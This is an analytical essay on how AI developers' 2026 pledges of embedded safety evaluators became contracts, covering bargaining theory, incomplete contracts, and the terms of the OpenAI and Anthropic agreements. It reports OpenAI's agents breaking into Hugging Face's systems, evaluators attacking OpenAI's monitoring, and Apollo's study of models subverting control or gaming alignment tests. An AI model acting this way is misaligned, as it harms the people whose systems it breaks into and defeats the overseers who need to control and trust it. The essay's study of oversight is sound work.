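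Sun also thought that hardly anyone outside the field would have an opinion on embedded evaluators specifically. People want someone to check these companies, and a pledge can satisfy much of that demand before anyone has written a contract. The pledge may therefore reduce the pressure that would have secured good terms.

One objection to negotiating now is that pressure may grow. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A worse incident next year might let the public side ask for more than it could get now.

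Suppose such an incident would move the fallbacks to 30 for the public side and 5 for the company. The public side would then get 62.5. By waiting, it risks losing 27.5 units for the chance of gaining 7.5, so waiting is better on average only if the incident is at least 79% likely. Other figures would give another threshold, and the calculation ignores the harm the incident would do. It also assumes that nobody can reopen a contract signed today. If the contract allows reopening, the public side can sign now and still ask for more later.

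### Who fills the gaps in a promise

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves some situations uncovered. All real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and some things cannot be proved in court. Oliver Hart developed the leading theory of such contracts with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and John Moore in 1990. Their theory focuses on who holds the *residual control rights*, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner of the asset normally holds them. A developer owns its models, records and offices, so if a contract promises "appropriate" access, the developer in practice decides what is appropriate.

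The theory also explains *hold-up*, in which one party invests in a relationship and the other then uses that investment to extract better terms. Suppose an evaluator could spend 30 units on tools that work only with one developer's training system, and the findings would be worth 50 to the two of them together. The tools are worth building, but once the evaluator has built them, it can't recover the 30 elsewhere. If the contract left the use of the tools open, the developer can now bargain over it. An equal split of the 50 would give the evaluator 25, less than the 30 it spent, so an evaluator that foresees this will not build the tools.

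Embedded evaluators make many investments of this kind. They hire staff, spend months learning how a developer works and may have to turn down work from its rivals. If the developer then excludes from the evaluation a training run that the contract never mentioned, they can either accept the exclusion or leave and lose much of what they invested.

Hold-up can also hurt the developer. A developer can't take back what it has shown an evaluator, and a contract that didn't specify what the evaluator may publish would expose the developer to a dispute over its trade secrets. Developers therefore have their own reason to agree on publication and redaction terms before giving an evaluator access.

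So far, the developers have settled most of the terms their offers left open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and can almost dictate terms. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access. In his account, as quoted by thezvi, he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and nobody had a good answer. Under the agreements that followed in November, none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

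European law had a similar gap, but a public authority is filling it. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access to models through APIs, which let outside software query a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is hardly more precise than Altman's post. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft EU text under which those means include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. So a vague early promise need not lead to weak terms if someone other than the developer has the power to interpret it.

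### Whether trust improves vague terms

Developers can reasonably object to fixing every term at the start, because two organisations that have never worked together don't know what can go wrong and may agree to more once they do. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship, as The Indian Express reported. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, is in the highest tier, where it has employee-like access and doesn't need approval. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review, according to a Reuters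 report carried by Channel NewsAsia.

OpenAI's terms also improved with experience. When METR and Redwood Research attacked its monitoring system in the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected more transparency in future. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publish two reports and explain how any redactions affected Apollo's conclusions.

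Trust may not have been the cause, because both companies were also under heavy public pressure that autumn. If a developer has promised only to "consider" better terms, an evaluator that hopes for them has a reason to be agreeable. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates this with an invented evaluator who fears he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing. Anthropic's tiers would be less prone to this problem if the company published what an evaluator must do to move up.

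### The pull of the first contract

People tend to keep whatever terms they start with. In a 2001 paper, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a US company that began to enrol new employees in its pension savings plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves. Many of the new employees also kept the plan's default contribution of 3% of pay and its default investment fund, a combination that very few employees picked when they had to choose. A default can therefore raise participation while holding people to a low standard.

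Well-paid lawyers do the same with contracts. In 2000 a Brussels court interpreted a standard clause in government bonds in a way that let one creditor block Peru's payments to the others. In a 2013 book, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott found that lawyers kept copying the clause into new bonds for years, though few could explain its purpose. Copying saves work, and a lawyer who removes a familiar clause has to explain why.

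Some developers already have contracts they can use as a starting point for new agreements. One contract seen by Reuters can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and a lawyer who drafts the next agreement from it would start with that restriction in place. OpenAI expects its first agreements to have influence too. It told NPR that it would share what it learned to "help establish best practices" for embedded evaluation across the industry. If that happens, the terms that evaluators negotiated in autumn 2026 will also affect others who had no say in them.

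### Terms that come too early

If first contracts are hard to change, it may be a mistake to write them before anyone knows how to evaluate these models well. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become more variable with each step from a single model to a group of agents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Office was still asking experts in June 2026 how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be.

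AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, illustrates the danger. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He says this happened in METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's share listing, when one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide the talks, but the checklist answer was still "No". The loophole could spread as more evaluators adopt the standard.

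But immature science doesn't explain this loophole, because medical and scientific journals solved the problem long ago. PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and evaluators could adopt that rule now. The objection about timing applies to test methods, pass marks and perhaps evaluators' qualifications. It is much weaker against early terms on publication, retaliation or conflicts of interest, because a better test won't make a right to publish obsolete. Cotra's own view that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible supports securing that right early.

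A signed contract may also give false assurance. An evaluator can have on-site access and the source code and still lack a test that detects what matters, a problem summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings that evaluators test. If legislators take the contract as proof that someone is managing the risk, they may lose interest in a law, which would leave the company better off if later talks fail. A vague pledge can have the same effect, but a detailed contract at least shows outsiders what it excludes.

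### Demands that deter developers

If evaluators ask for too much, a developer may invite nobody. In the bargaining example, the company accepts any deal that leaves it more than its fallback. A demand for 60 units leaves it 40, which it would accept if its fallback were 10 and refuse if it were 50. The public side doesn't know the company's true fallback, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate it.

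The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should be able to choose when outsiders assess a model, and in how much depth, based on what is most likely to produce meaningful results. That depends, it says, on the model, its use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. A contract that fixed the timing and depth in advance would take that choice away, which gives a developer another reason not to sign.

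How much deterrence matters depends on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised access in public, so they had something to lose by walking away. Meta and xAI had signed only the White House Accord, which they could satisfy with any independent auditor or evaluator, so a demanding evaluator might lose their business to a more lenient one. thezvi welcomed OpenAI's November agreements partly because nobody was forcing the company to do anything.

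### Clauses that settle some matters and leave others open

The parties can immediately fix the terms that depend on bargaining power, such as publication, and postpone those that depend on better science, such as test methods. Several kinds of clause help with this, though each can fail.

The parties can agree on minimum conditions first and negotiate anything beyond them later. The evaluators' open letter of September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposes a set. Its signatories ask that evaluators be able to speak to a company's board unfiltered, that companies embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, and that any redaction process have a time limit. They also want evaluators' funding to be secure after an unflattering report. A short public list partly answers the worry about deterring developers, because a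 developer can read it before inviting anyone and know that the basic demands won't grow partway through.

Exceptions can undermine a minimum standard. The letter allows redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and a developer could claim that for almost any training method. Companies may also do no more than the minimum. Apollo Research describes its principles for embedded evaluation as "a minimal starting point", but a developer that met them could still advertise that it had met the evaluators' standard.

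The contract can leave test methods open but set a deadline, such as 31 March, for the parties to agree on them. This addresses the objection that the science is immature, since evaluators get time to learn what works. Without a deadline, the parties may leave the methods unsettled. When OpenAI announced its November agreements, it said that a second, broader review by METR of its monitoring was "pending mutual agreement" on scope.

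A deadline for settling a missing term fails when the party that owes the term can rewrite the deadline. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to define the safeguard level ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The original plan included capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching those thresholds. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but without the detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic could make that change alone because the policy was its own document. A deadline in a contract is harder to change, though courts don't always enforce a promise to agree on something later.

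A deadline for settling the terms works better if the contract also specifies what happens when the parties miss it. For example, it could let evaluators interview any member of the risk staff in private if they haven't agreed on interview rules with the developer by 31 March. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced a related idea in 1989, the *penalty default*, which is a rule that one party dislikes enough to have a reason to negotiate a better one.

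Such a default answers the argument that trust will improve vague terms. The parties can still agree on something better if trust grows, but the developer doesn't automatically get its way if trust doesn't grow. In the bargaining example, a default can keep the fallbacks for that one term at 20 and 10 after pressure has faded, so the public side still gets 55. The default fails if the developer can escape it by ending the whole agreement, so early termination needs a penalty. A harsh default may also stop the developer from signing, and a badly designed one may last, as the 3% pension contribution did.

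The parties can meet to review the terms every six months and within 30 days of any serious incident. The regular meetings let them adopt better tests. The meetings after incidents respond to the objection that pressure on the developer may grow later, because evaluators who signed early can still ask for more when their position is strongest. But a review can also reopen the terms at a bad time for the evaluators. If the public has lost interest, the developer may use the meeting to take back what it conceded.

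The contract can let reviews strengthen evaluators' rights but never weaken them, so that an early standard is less likely to fix weak terms for good. The Paris climate agreement has a similar provision, under which each country's new plan should go further than its last one. Such a rule can fail, as it did when Brazil's 2020 update kept the same percentage cuts in emissions but recalculated the baseline, which let the country emit more. A developer could likewise keep its promise of access to "all training records" but record less. The rule may also make a developer cautious at the start, because it can't withdraw a generous term that turns out badly. An exception for proven security problems would help, provided that someone other than the developer judges the proof.

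An equal-treatment clause would extend any right that a developer gives one evaluator to all the others. This addresses the problem of evaluators staying agreeable in the hope of better terms, because none could earn a privilege that the rest lack. But it can also discourage developers from offering generous terms. A 1990 US law gave Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, the right to the lowest price that drug makers offered other buyers. The economist Fiona Scott Morton found that some brand-name drugs then became more expensive, because giving one customer a discount now cost the maker much more. Similarly, a developer that had to give every evaluator the same access as METR might not give it to any. Evaluators also have different needs, and a biology specialist may have no use for the training code. The clause would do less harm if it covered only publication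 rights and protection from retaliation.

If all the credible evaluators jointly insist on the same minimum terms, a developer can't avoid those terms by switching from one to another, so its fallback in negotiations is worse. This addresses one form of the worry about deterrence, that a company will replace a demanding evaluator with a lenient one. It does nothing about a company that prefers to have no evaluator, and it may make that choice more likely.

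The open letter is a step towards joint bargaining, but its signatories signed in a personal capacity and no organisation promised to refuse worse terms. One signatory, Jacob Steinhardt, runs the evaluator Transluce, which in November accepted a six-week engagement at OpenAI with access that thezvi judged well short of an employee's. A small organisation may sensibly prefer six weeks of access to none, which is why joint refusals tend to collapse. Large consultancies may never join them. Competition law is another obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that a group of court-appointed defence lawyers had broken the law by jointly refusing new cases until their fees rose. Evaluators who jointly refused work until they got publication rights would have a more sympathetic cause, but competition law can cover terms other than price.

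## From public pledge to signed contract, September to December 2026

The agreements that followed the September pledges allow the closest comparison so far between an offer of embedded evaluation and the resulting terms. Some of the evaluators who negotiated these agreements had already worked inside OpenAI that summer.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total, Reuters reported. They told the company about gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

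If OpenAI had limited the three outside evaluators to two days, they would have had to write their report from incomplete records. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, but it came to at most 18 working days between them, for an incident with far more material than they could read themselves. More time would not have solved everything. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that there are no good methods yet for understanding what a large group of agents is doing and why.

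OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions, although their worry about deterring future invitations affected the editing.

Comments from the company are useful when investigators have misread a log or written an unclear sentence. Changes of emphasis are harder for readers to assess, because they can make a main finding look minor without removing any facts. The investigators' worry also extended beyond OpenAI to every developer that might consider inviting outside investigators, so a guarantee of continued access from OpenAI would have removed only part of it.

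### The talks in October

OpenAI published its own ideas about the terms on 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that they consisted of four areas for evaluators to work on and seven principles, including giving developers time to fix findings before publication. Computer security researchers often give companies this kind of delay so that attackers can't use a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes sense when evaluators find a new way around a model's safeguards, but much less sense when they find that a company skipped a test its own policy requires, since publishing that promptly wouldn't help attackers.

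By 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said publicly that evaluators should control their own findings. Yet two people with knowledge of the negotiations told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on that date. By 8 October, according to one person familiar with the matter, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

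Neither reply flatly contradicts the report. Anthropic's could be true even if the account described some discussions accurately, and a company can control the most important passages without approving the full text. But the claim about 5 October comes from unnamed people who may have had a stake in the outcome. Companies also often open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get.

The evaluators did fairly well on editorial control in the end. METR obtained the right to publish its work at Anthropic without the company's approval, and OpenAI's November agreements leave the conclusions to the evaluators, though with restrictions on evidence and on some models. The precise wording of the September promises may have helped, since anyone could see that a veto in a draft contract contradicted "without editorial control". The phrase "employee-like access" was less precise and gave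 evaluators less to point to.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During the same negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration.

All three have since criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, had watched evaluators haggle over access in the week he left.

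The dismissed employees' argument about the agreements doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals, because anyone can compare the published terms with the pledge. They do have a motive to criticise their former employer, having just lost their jobs.

The dismissals are much harder to judge from outside. If the researchers passed on secrets unrelated to safety, most companies would have objected. But if they gave investigators something they needed, OpenAI punished the kind of help that embedded evaluation relies on.

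### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for scope, secure on-site workspace, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. Evaluators may receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints. Access is "based on what each evaluation needs", as quoted in ITPro. Each organisation's task and terms are different.

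**Apollo Research.** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. That is roughly 500 working days, against 18 for the summer investigation. The team will look into whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

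- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo can examine training code and data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can also withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it is technically infeasible. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

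The limit on periods matters most for the claim about internal use. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI used a model internally for 50 weeks, that the model attempted subversion in three of them, and that Apollo may examine ten weeks chosen at random. The chance that Apollo's sample includes none of the three is

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) ≈ 0.50.

Apollo would have a 50% chance of finding nothing, even if it caught every attempt in the weeks it examined. The chance would be higher if OpenAI proposed the weeks and left out those that had worried its staff. A clean sample therefore could not prove OpenAI's claim, although one clear attempt would disprove it. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, made a similar point about the whole pilot, saying that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI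 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the logs for that week, it can check them and publish what it finds. If the week lies outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo could not confirm something, but they might never learn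 what it was.

There are sensible reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember and repeat rumours, and one person's remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. A formal attestation would also be harder for OpenAI to disown later. But the rule could expose employees, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed when it requests an attestation. If only a few people knew about it, OpenAI could guess who had spoken. After three dismissals over information-sharing, staff would have reason to consider this before answering questions.

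Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and state which questions it could not assess.

OpenAI asked METR to look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). METR may sample checkpoints, transcripts of training and testing, and records from systems that monitor for misalignment. Within this one run, METR sets its own priorities and decides how to test the model.

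Choosing the "largest" run helps because OpenAI can't easily adjust that criterion to avoid an embarrassing run, although a smaller run could turn out to be more worrying. The scope is still narrower than METR proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face, thezvi notes. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still had no agreed scope.

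Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training, including tests for deception and manipulation. They will have access to a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited written reasoning. They will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documents.

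Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

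This reporting duty is probably the most valuable clause in the agreement. OpenAI can still withhold any records it wants, but outsiders can see each refusal and judge whether the refusals follow a pattern. For example, rejecting three requests for dangerous biological data looks very different from rejecting three requests about a particular training run.

Publication is more restricted. Transluce has editorial control over its report and can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This exclusion is serious because embedded evaluators are supposed to show the public what goes on before release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, it couldn't publish that finding unless the same problem appeared in a released model.

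The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People with authority over OpenAI will therefore receive the unredacted report, as the White House Accord calls for. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, which it may also contact directly. But nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation decides these disputes. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

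**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. They will publish some of what they learn, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and the description fits. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer fix its models is different from telling the public how well the developer is doing. thezvi's post also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

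The table compares the agreements with what OpenAI had said in September.

| Term | OpenAI's September statements | November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The same" as Anthropic, which had promised checks on safety practices, incidents and training | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring; no audit of whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies |
| Access to systems | "Employee-like" | Agreed models and records |
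| Access to staff | "Employee-like" | Approved employees; no internal messages |
| Choice of evaluator | "Independent" | OpenAI chose the four organisations and approves Transluce's staff |
| Payment | Nothing | None for Transluce, apart from computing and equipment |
| Publication | "Editorial independence"; time to fix findings first | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions; OpenAI may request redactions; no Transluce results on internal-only models |
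| Duration | Nothing, unless "the same" includes "ongoing" | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Disputes | Nothing | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and a board committee |

The agreements' terms on publication come close to what OpenAI said in September, with the large exception of internal-only models. The agreements fall furthest short on scope and access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The two are probably Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of their assessments mention "researchers who can provide context".

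### What Anthropic agreed to

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work of evaluating models, attacking them to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over the next five years building capacity for this work. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, far more than METR had been raising.

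According to the announcement, embedded evaluators in general can follow decisions about how a company builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic lists narrower tasks for Faculty, all concerning models and safeguards. The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic says only that the work "will include" these tasks. But if Faculty does nothing else, it will not audit Anthropic's conduct. The four agreements at OpenAI also leave out an audit of the company's conduct.

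Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner, so it does not appear to meet a condition in the evaluators' open letter, which more than 100 researchers signed on the day of the announcement. The letter rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency critical. He is right, and Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic makes that trust harder to earn.

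Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI would help it evaluate Anthropic's models. A large consultancy can probably also hire and train staff faster than a small nonprofit. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture will take on similar work for other developers.

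The nonprofits METR and SecureBio have different arrangements with Anthropic. In September, Anthropic and METR were discussing terms under which METR would use its own money. METR obtained employee-level access in October, while SecureBio began in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers.

| Term | Amodei's essay | Faculty | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to internal risk teams | "Comparable to an employee's"; details open in September | Employee-level, without customer data, privileged legal exchanges and, as a rule, model architecture |
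| Choice of evaluator | METR as an example | Anthropic's choice | Anthropic's choice |
| Payment | Open | Anthropic pays | METR's own funding |
| Publication | Key findings "without editorial control" | Open in September | No approval needed |

METR's terms come closest to the September pledge, but their exclusions matter because evaluators without details of a model's architecture may struggle to explain why a monitoring method works on one model and fails on another. Faculty's terms were too incomplete in September to compare with what the pledge said about publication. If Anthropic treated Faculty as a new evaluator under the policy it described to Reuters in October, it could decide whether to approve Faculty's reports. Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, would then lack a publication right that Amodei had promised to embedded evaluators in general.

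METR has critics too, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The two evaluators therefore raise different concerns, about business income at Accenture and personal connections at METR. Having both is better than having either alone, provided they can publish their disagreements.

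### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other four signatories of the White House Accord promised less in September, so there is less to hold them to. Earlier in the year, Google and Meta had let METR test internal models for its risk report, and Google DeepMind and xAI had signed testing agreements with the US government in May. None of these arrangements placed evaluators inside a company for a continuing period.

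Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but made no pledge of his own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the essay's premise. At a conference in September he argued that companies are responsible for the safety of their own products, and that a company that isn't confident in a product should not release it. This rule is reasonable for most products, but it leaves the judgement to the company. It also covers only release, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing. Two weeks later Huang signed the accord, which includes a promise of an outside auditor or evaluator.

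Microsoft did not sign, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators and warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. His warning has some merit, because the same few evaluators work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR is one of them, and if it misses a type of failure at one company, it may well miss it at the other.

Until a law requires more, a company that signed only the accord can choose a much weaker check than METR's at Anthropic and still comply.

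### Retreat or first pilot

Critics of the November agreements think OpenAI has gone back on its pledge, and comparing the agreements with the pledge supports this view. Altman promised employee-like access without qualification, but one of the evaluators says in writing that it did not receive this access. Employees can normally read internal messages and speak to colleagues without an approved list.

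OpenAI also says in its announcement that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. The announcement does not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, as thezvi points out. He considers the claim about the accord plausible. The accord covers only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, and assessments of OpenAI's monitoring and alignment tests could satisfy that. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, it has little reason to go further. ITPro treats the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI's hand, but the sentence it quotes does not mention pressure.

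OpenAI's defenders can answer that these are pilots. OpenAI calls them a first phase, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is fair compared with earlier practice. In the summer, outsiders had six days to investigate a past incident. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let several organisations examine training records and unreleased models for weeks or months. Companies normally limit new arrangements of this kind, and the evaluators judged the terms good enough to sign.

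The lack of standards does not fully explain OpenAI's caution, because Anthropic gave METR employee-level access that same autumn without such standards. OpenAI already knew METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack and tested OpenAI's monitoring. Litigation may also have made OpenAI cautious. California sued it in the week of the announcement, and a company that expects litigation has a reason to limit who reads its internal messages, though OpenAI has not given that explanation.

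The agreements are both real progress and less than Altman promised. What remains uncertain is whether OpenAI intends to close the gap. Transluce's six weeks should end in January, and Apollo's four months around March if its team started when OpenAI announced the agreement. Several later events would help decide the question:

- OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. If it happens on those terms, the pilot reading gains a lot. A delay, or a second assessment as narrow as the first, would favour the critics.
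- Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI declined, and Apollo can disclose refused attestations. A few refusals with specific security reasons would fit a cautious pilot. Repeated refusals on one subject would look like concealment.
- METR's second assessment needs an agreed scope. If the parties still have none by the spring, "pending mutual agreement" will have worked as a polite refusal.
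- OpenAI could let an evaluator audit whether it follows its own safety policies, or lift the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Either step would be hard to explain if the company wanted only to satisfy the accord.
- An evaluator may publish something damaging. If OpenAI then renews that evaluator's access on the same or better terms, it will have accepted a cost that a company interested only in appearances would try to avoid.

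Extending a pilot after a flattering report would reveal much less, since a developer would do that whether or not it had retreated.

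## Making a commitment enforceable without a new law

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Existing law offers several ways to involve someone outside OpenAI. For each, it helps to ask who can detect a breach, who has *standing* (the legal right to bring a case), what the sanction is, and whether the developer can withdraw.

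| Route | Who can detect a breach | Who can act | Sanction | Can the developer withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an evaluator | The evaluator, as far as its access reaches | The parties | Damages, usually small, or a court order | When the term ends, or earlier if the contract allows |
| OpenAI's 2025 settlement | State attorneys general and readers of public reports | The attorneys general | Whatever a court orders | In California, only with the state's written consent |
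| Deception law | Regulators with subpoenas; employees | The FTC and the states | Court orders and penalties | Yes, by no longer making the claim |
| Share prospectus | Investors, usually after bad news | People who bought the shares; the securities regulator | Compensation for a fall in the share price | Yes, if it was accurate at the time of the sale |
| Board committee | The committee | The committee; shareholders in narrow cases | Orders to management | Usually, because the board can change the committee |

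### Contracts and preliminary agreements

A full contract is the simplest route, but negotiating one takes months. In the meantime, a *preliminary agreement* can bind the parties to some terms, or to negotiating in good faith, while other terms stay open.

The leading American case is *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune*, which a federal court in New York decided in 1987. The Tribune Company, a media group, had signed a letter in which Teachers, an insurer, committed to lend it $76 million. The two companies set the main terms in the letter, called it a binding agreement and left the details for later. Interest rates then fell, and Tribune refused to go ahead unless the loan met an accounting condition that was not in the letter.

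Judge Pierre Leval ruled for Teachers. He reasoned that when parties settle the main terms and commit to working out the rest, neither may simply walk away or insist on conditions that contradict what they have settled, though they may still honestly fail to reach a final deal. He warned courts to start from a strong presumption that an unfinished deal binds nobody. To decide whether the evidence overcomes that presumption, a court looks at the wording, the negotiations, how much remains open, whether anyone has started to perform, and whether people normally put such deals into a full written contract.

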